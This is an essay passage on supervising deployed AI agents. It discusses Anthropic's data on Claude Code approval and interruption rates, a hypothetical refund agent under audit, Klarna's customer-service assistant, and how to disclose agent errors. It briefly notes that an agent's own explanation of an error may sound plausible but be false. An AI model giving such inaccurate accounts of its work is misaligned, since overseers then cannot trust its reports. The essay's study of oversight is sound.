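The agent changes after launch, and so does the way people supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

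Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise agents and have not necessarily stopped supervising them. Instead of approving each action in advance, they watch the work and step in when something needs correcting. If so, users can come to trust an agent more while still paying attention, which would be good for deployers.

The evidence for that is incomplete. Users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise even if people supervised less overall. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In 17 percent of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help, although the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). People who reach 750 sessions may also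 be those whom the agent suited from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, and that new users begin with approvals on by default.

Data from Anthropic's own staff somewhat supports the idea that trust followed performance. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded.

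But the study also suggests that people supervise agents less on complex tasks, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Among companies that build on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87 percent of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for highly complex ones. Anthropic thinks step-by-step approval becomes impractical as tasks grow longer, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action. Such a rule would cost Anthropic money because it sells agents, but the experiments on approval fatigue also support its view.

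The refund clerks can copy only part of this method. A programmer can test the agent's code and reverse a bad change before anyone uses it, but a clerk watching a refund go out has about a second to interrupt. The four-hour hold gives her time to step in, and the audit shows whether she does so often enough. The retailer should also track how long clerks spend on each draft and how many planted errors they catch, because both may fall as clerks get used to the agent.

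### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, the Swedish "buy now, pay later" lender, shows how a company can expand an agent too far and then partly correct the mistake. In 2024, it said its customer service assistant, built on OpenAI's technology, did the work of 700 people. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

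Klarna kept the assistant and added people beside it, though many reports treated the change as the end of the experiment. The hiring began with a trial of two freelancers. Around the same time, Klarna told Big Technology that the assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats, with the same average satisfaction score as human staff and 25 percent fewer repeat inquiries.

The assistant can match people's satisfaction scores and still give worse service. If it gets the easy questions and people get the hard ones, it should score higher than they do. Scores also measure how customers feel about an answer, and they may rate a wrong refusal well if it is quick and friendly. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it made nothing up but mostly recited documents and passed him on to a person. Customers could have trusted what it told them and still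 found it of little use.

The assistant has since grown. On an earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said it did the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). The same article quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who thought Klarna had "overpivoted" to AI. In November 2026, Klarna launched another assistant, for shopping, bookings and returns. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users has access so far.

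Klarna is clearly confident in AI customer service again, but it is harder to judge whether its customers are. The figures on satisfaction and repeat inquiries date from around the time of Siemiatkowski's admission, and the later figures cover workload and savings. A better test would be the share of customers who ask for a person at the start of a chat, and whether it falls while that option stays as easy to find.

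### What to disclose after an error

Suppose an audit finds that the refund agent has been using the wrong delivery date for parcels collected from a depot, and so has wrongly refused 100 customers a week for four weeks. The retailer owes these 400 customers $60 each, or about $24,000 in total.

The retailer should write to all 400 customers, including those who never complained. The message should explain that an automated system used the wrong date, that the refund is on its way, and how to reach a person authorized to correct any remaining problem. Customers should not have to apply again. If the retailer doesn't yet know the cause, it should say so and give a date for the next update. It should not pass on the agent's own explanation, which may sound plausible but be false.

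Siemiatkowski's admission about Klarna was unusually frank for a chief executive, but it concerned the company's priorities, so a customer who got a bad answer could not have learned from it whether her case needed correcting.

Staff need more detail, and they need it sooner. Clerks who answer the phone must know which customers the error affects before the letters arrive. Those who review drafts need to know what kind of case went wrong, so that they take more care with depot parcels rather than with every case. The retailer should also give staff regular audit results when there has been no error to report. These should state both that the agent gets 97 percent of unreviewed cases right and that 200 customers a week get a wrong decision from it. The two figures describe the same performance, but staff who hear only one will probably trust the agent too much or too little. It also helps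 to include the clerks' own error rate on similar cases, if the retailer has measured it.

What the retailer must tell a regulator depends on the error and the country. A wrong refusal may require no report, but if the agent had emailed customers' addresses to strangers, data protection law in the EU and the UK could require the retailer to notify the regulator within days. A useful report would give the dates, the number of people affected, the data involved, the versions of the model and instructions, and what the retailer has done to stop the error. It should separate what staff have confirmed from what they suspect, because early counts are often wrong.

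The retailer has reasons to withhold some information. A public description of a weak check could help fraudsters until the retailer has fixed it, and a log may contain other customers' data. A manager may also fear that disclosure will scare people away from an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did. That can happen, but publishing the error rates of both the agent and the clerks is fairer than saying nothing. If customers later discover that the retailer knew about the refusals for months, they will have good reason to doubt its other figures.
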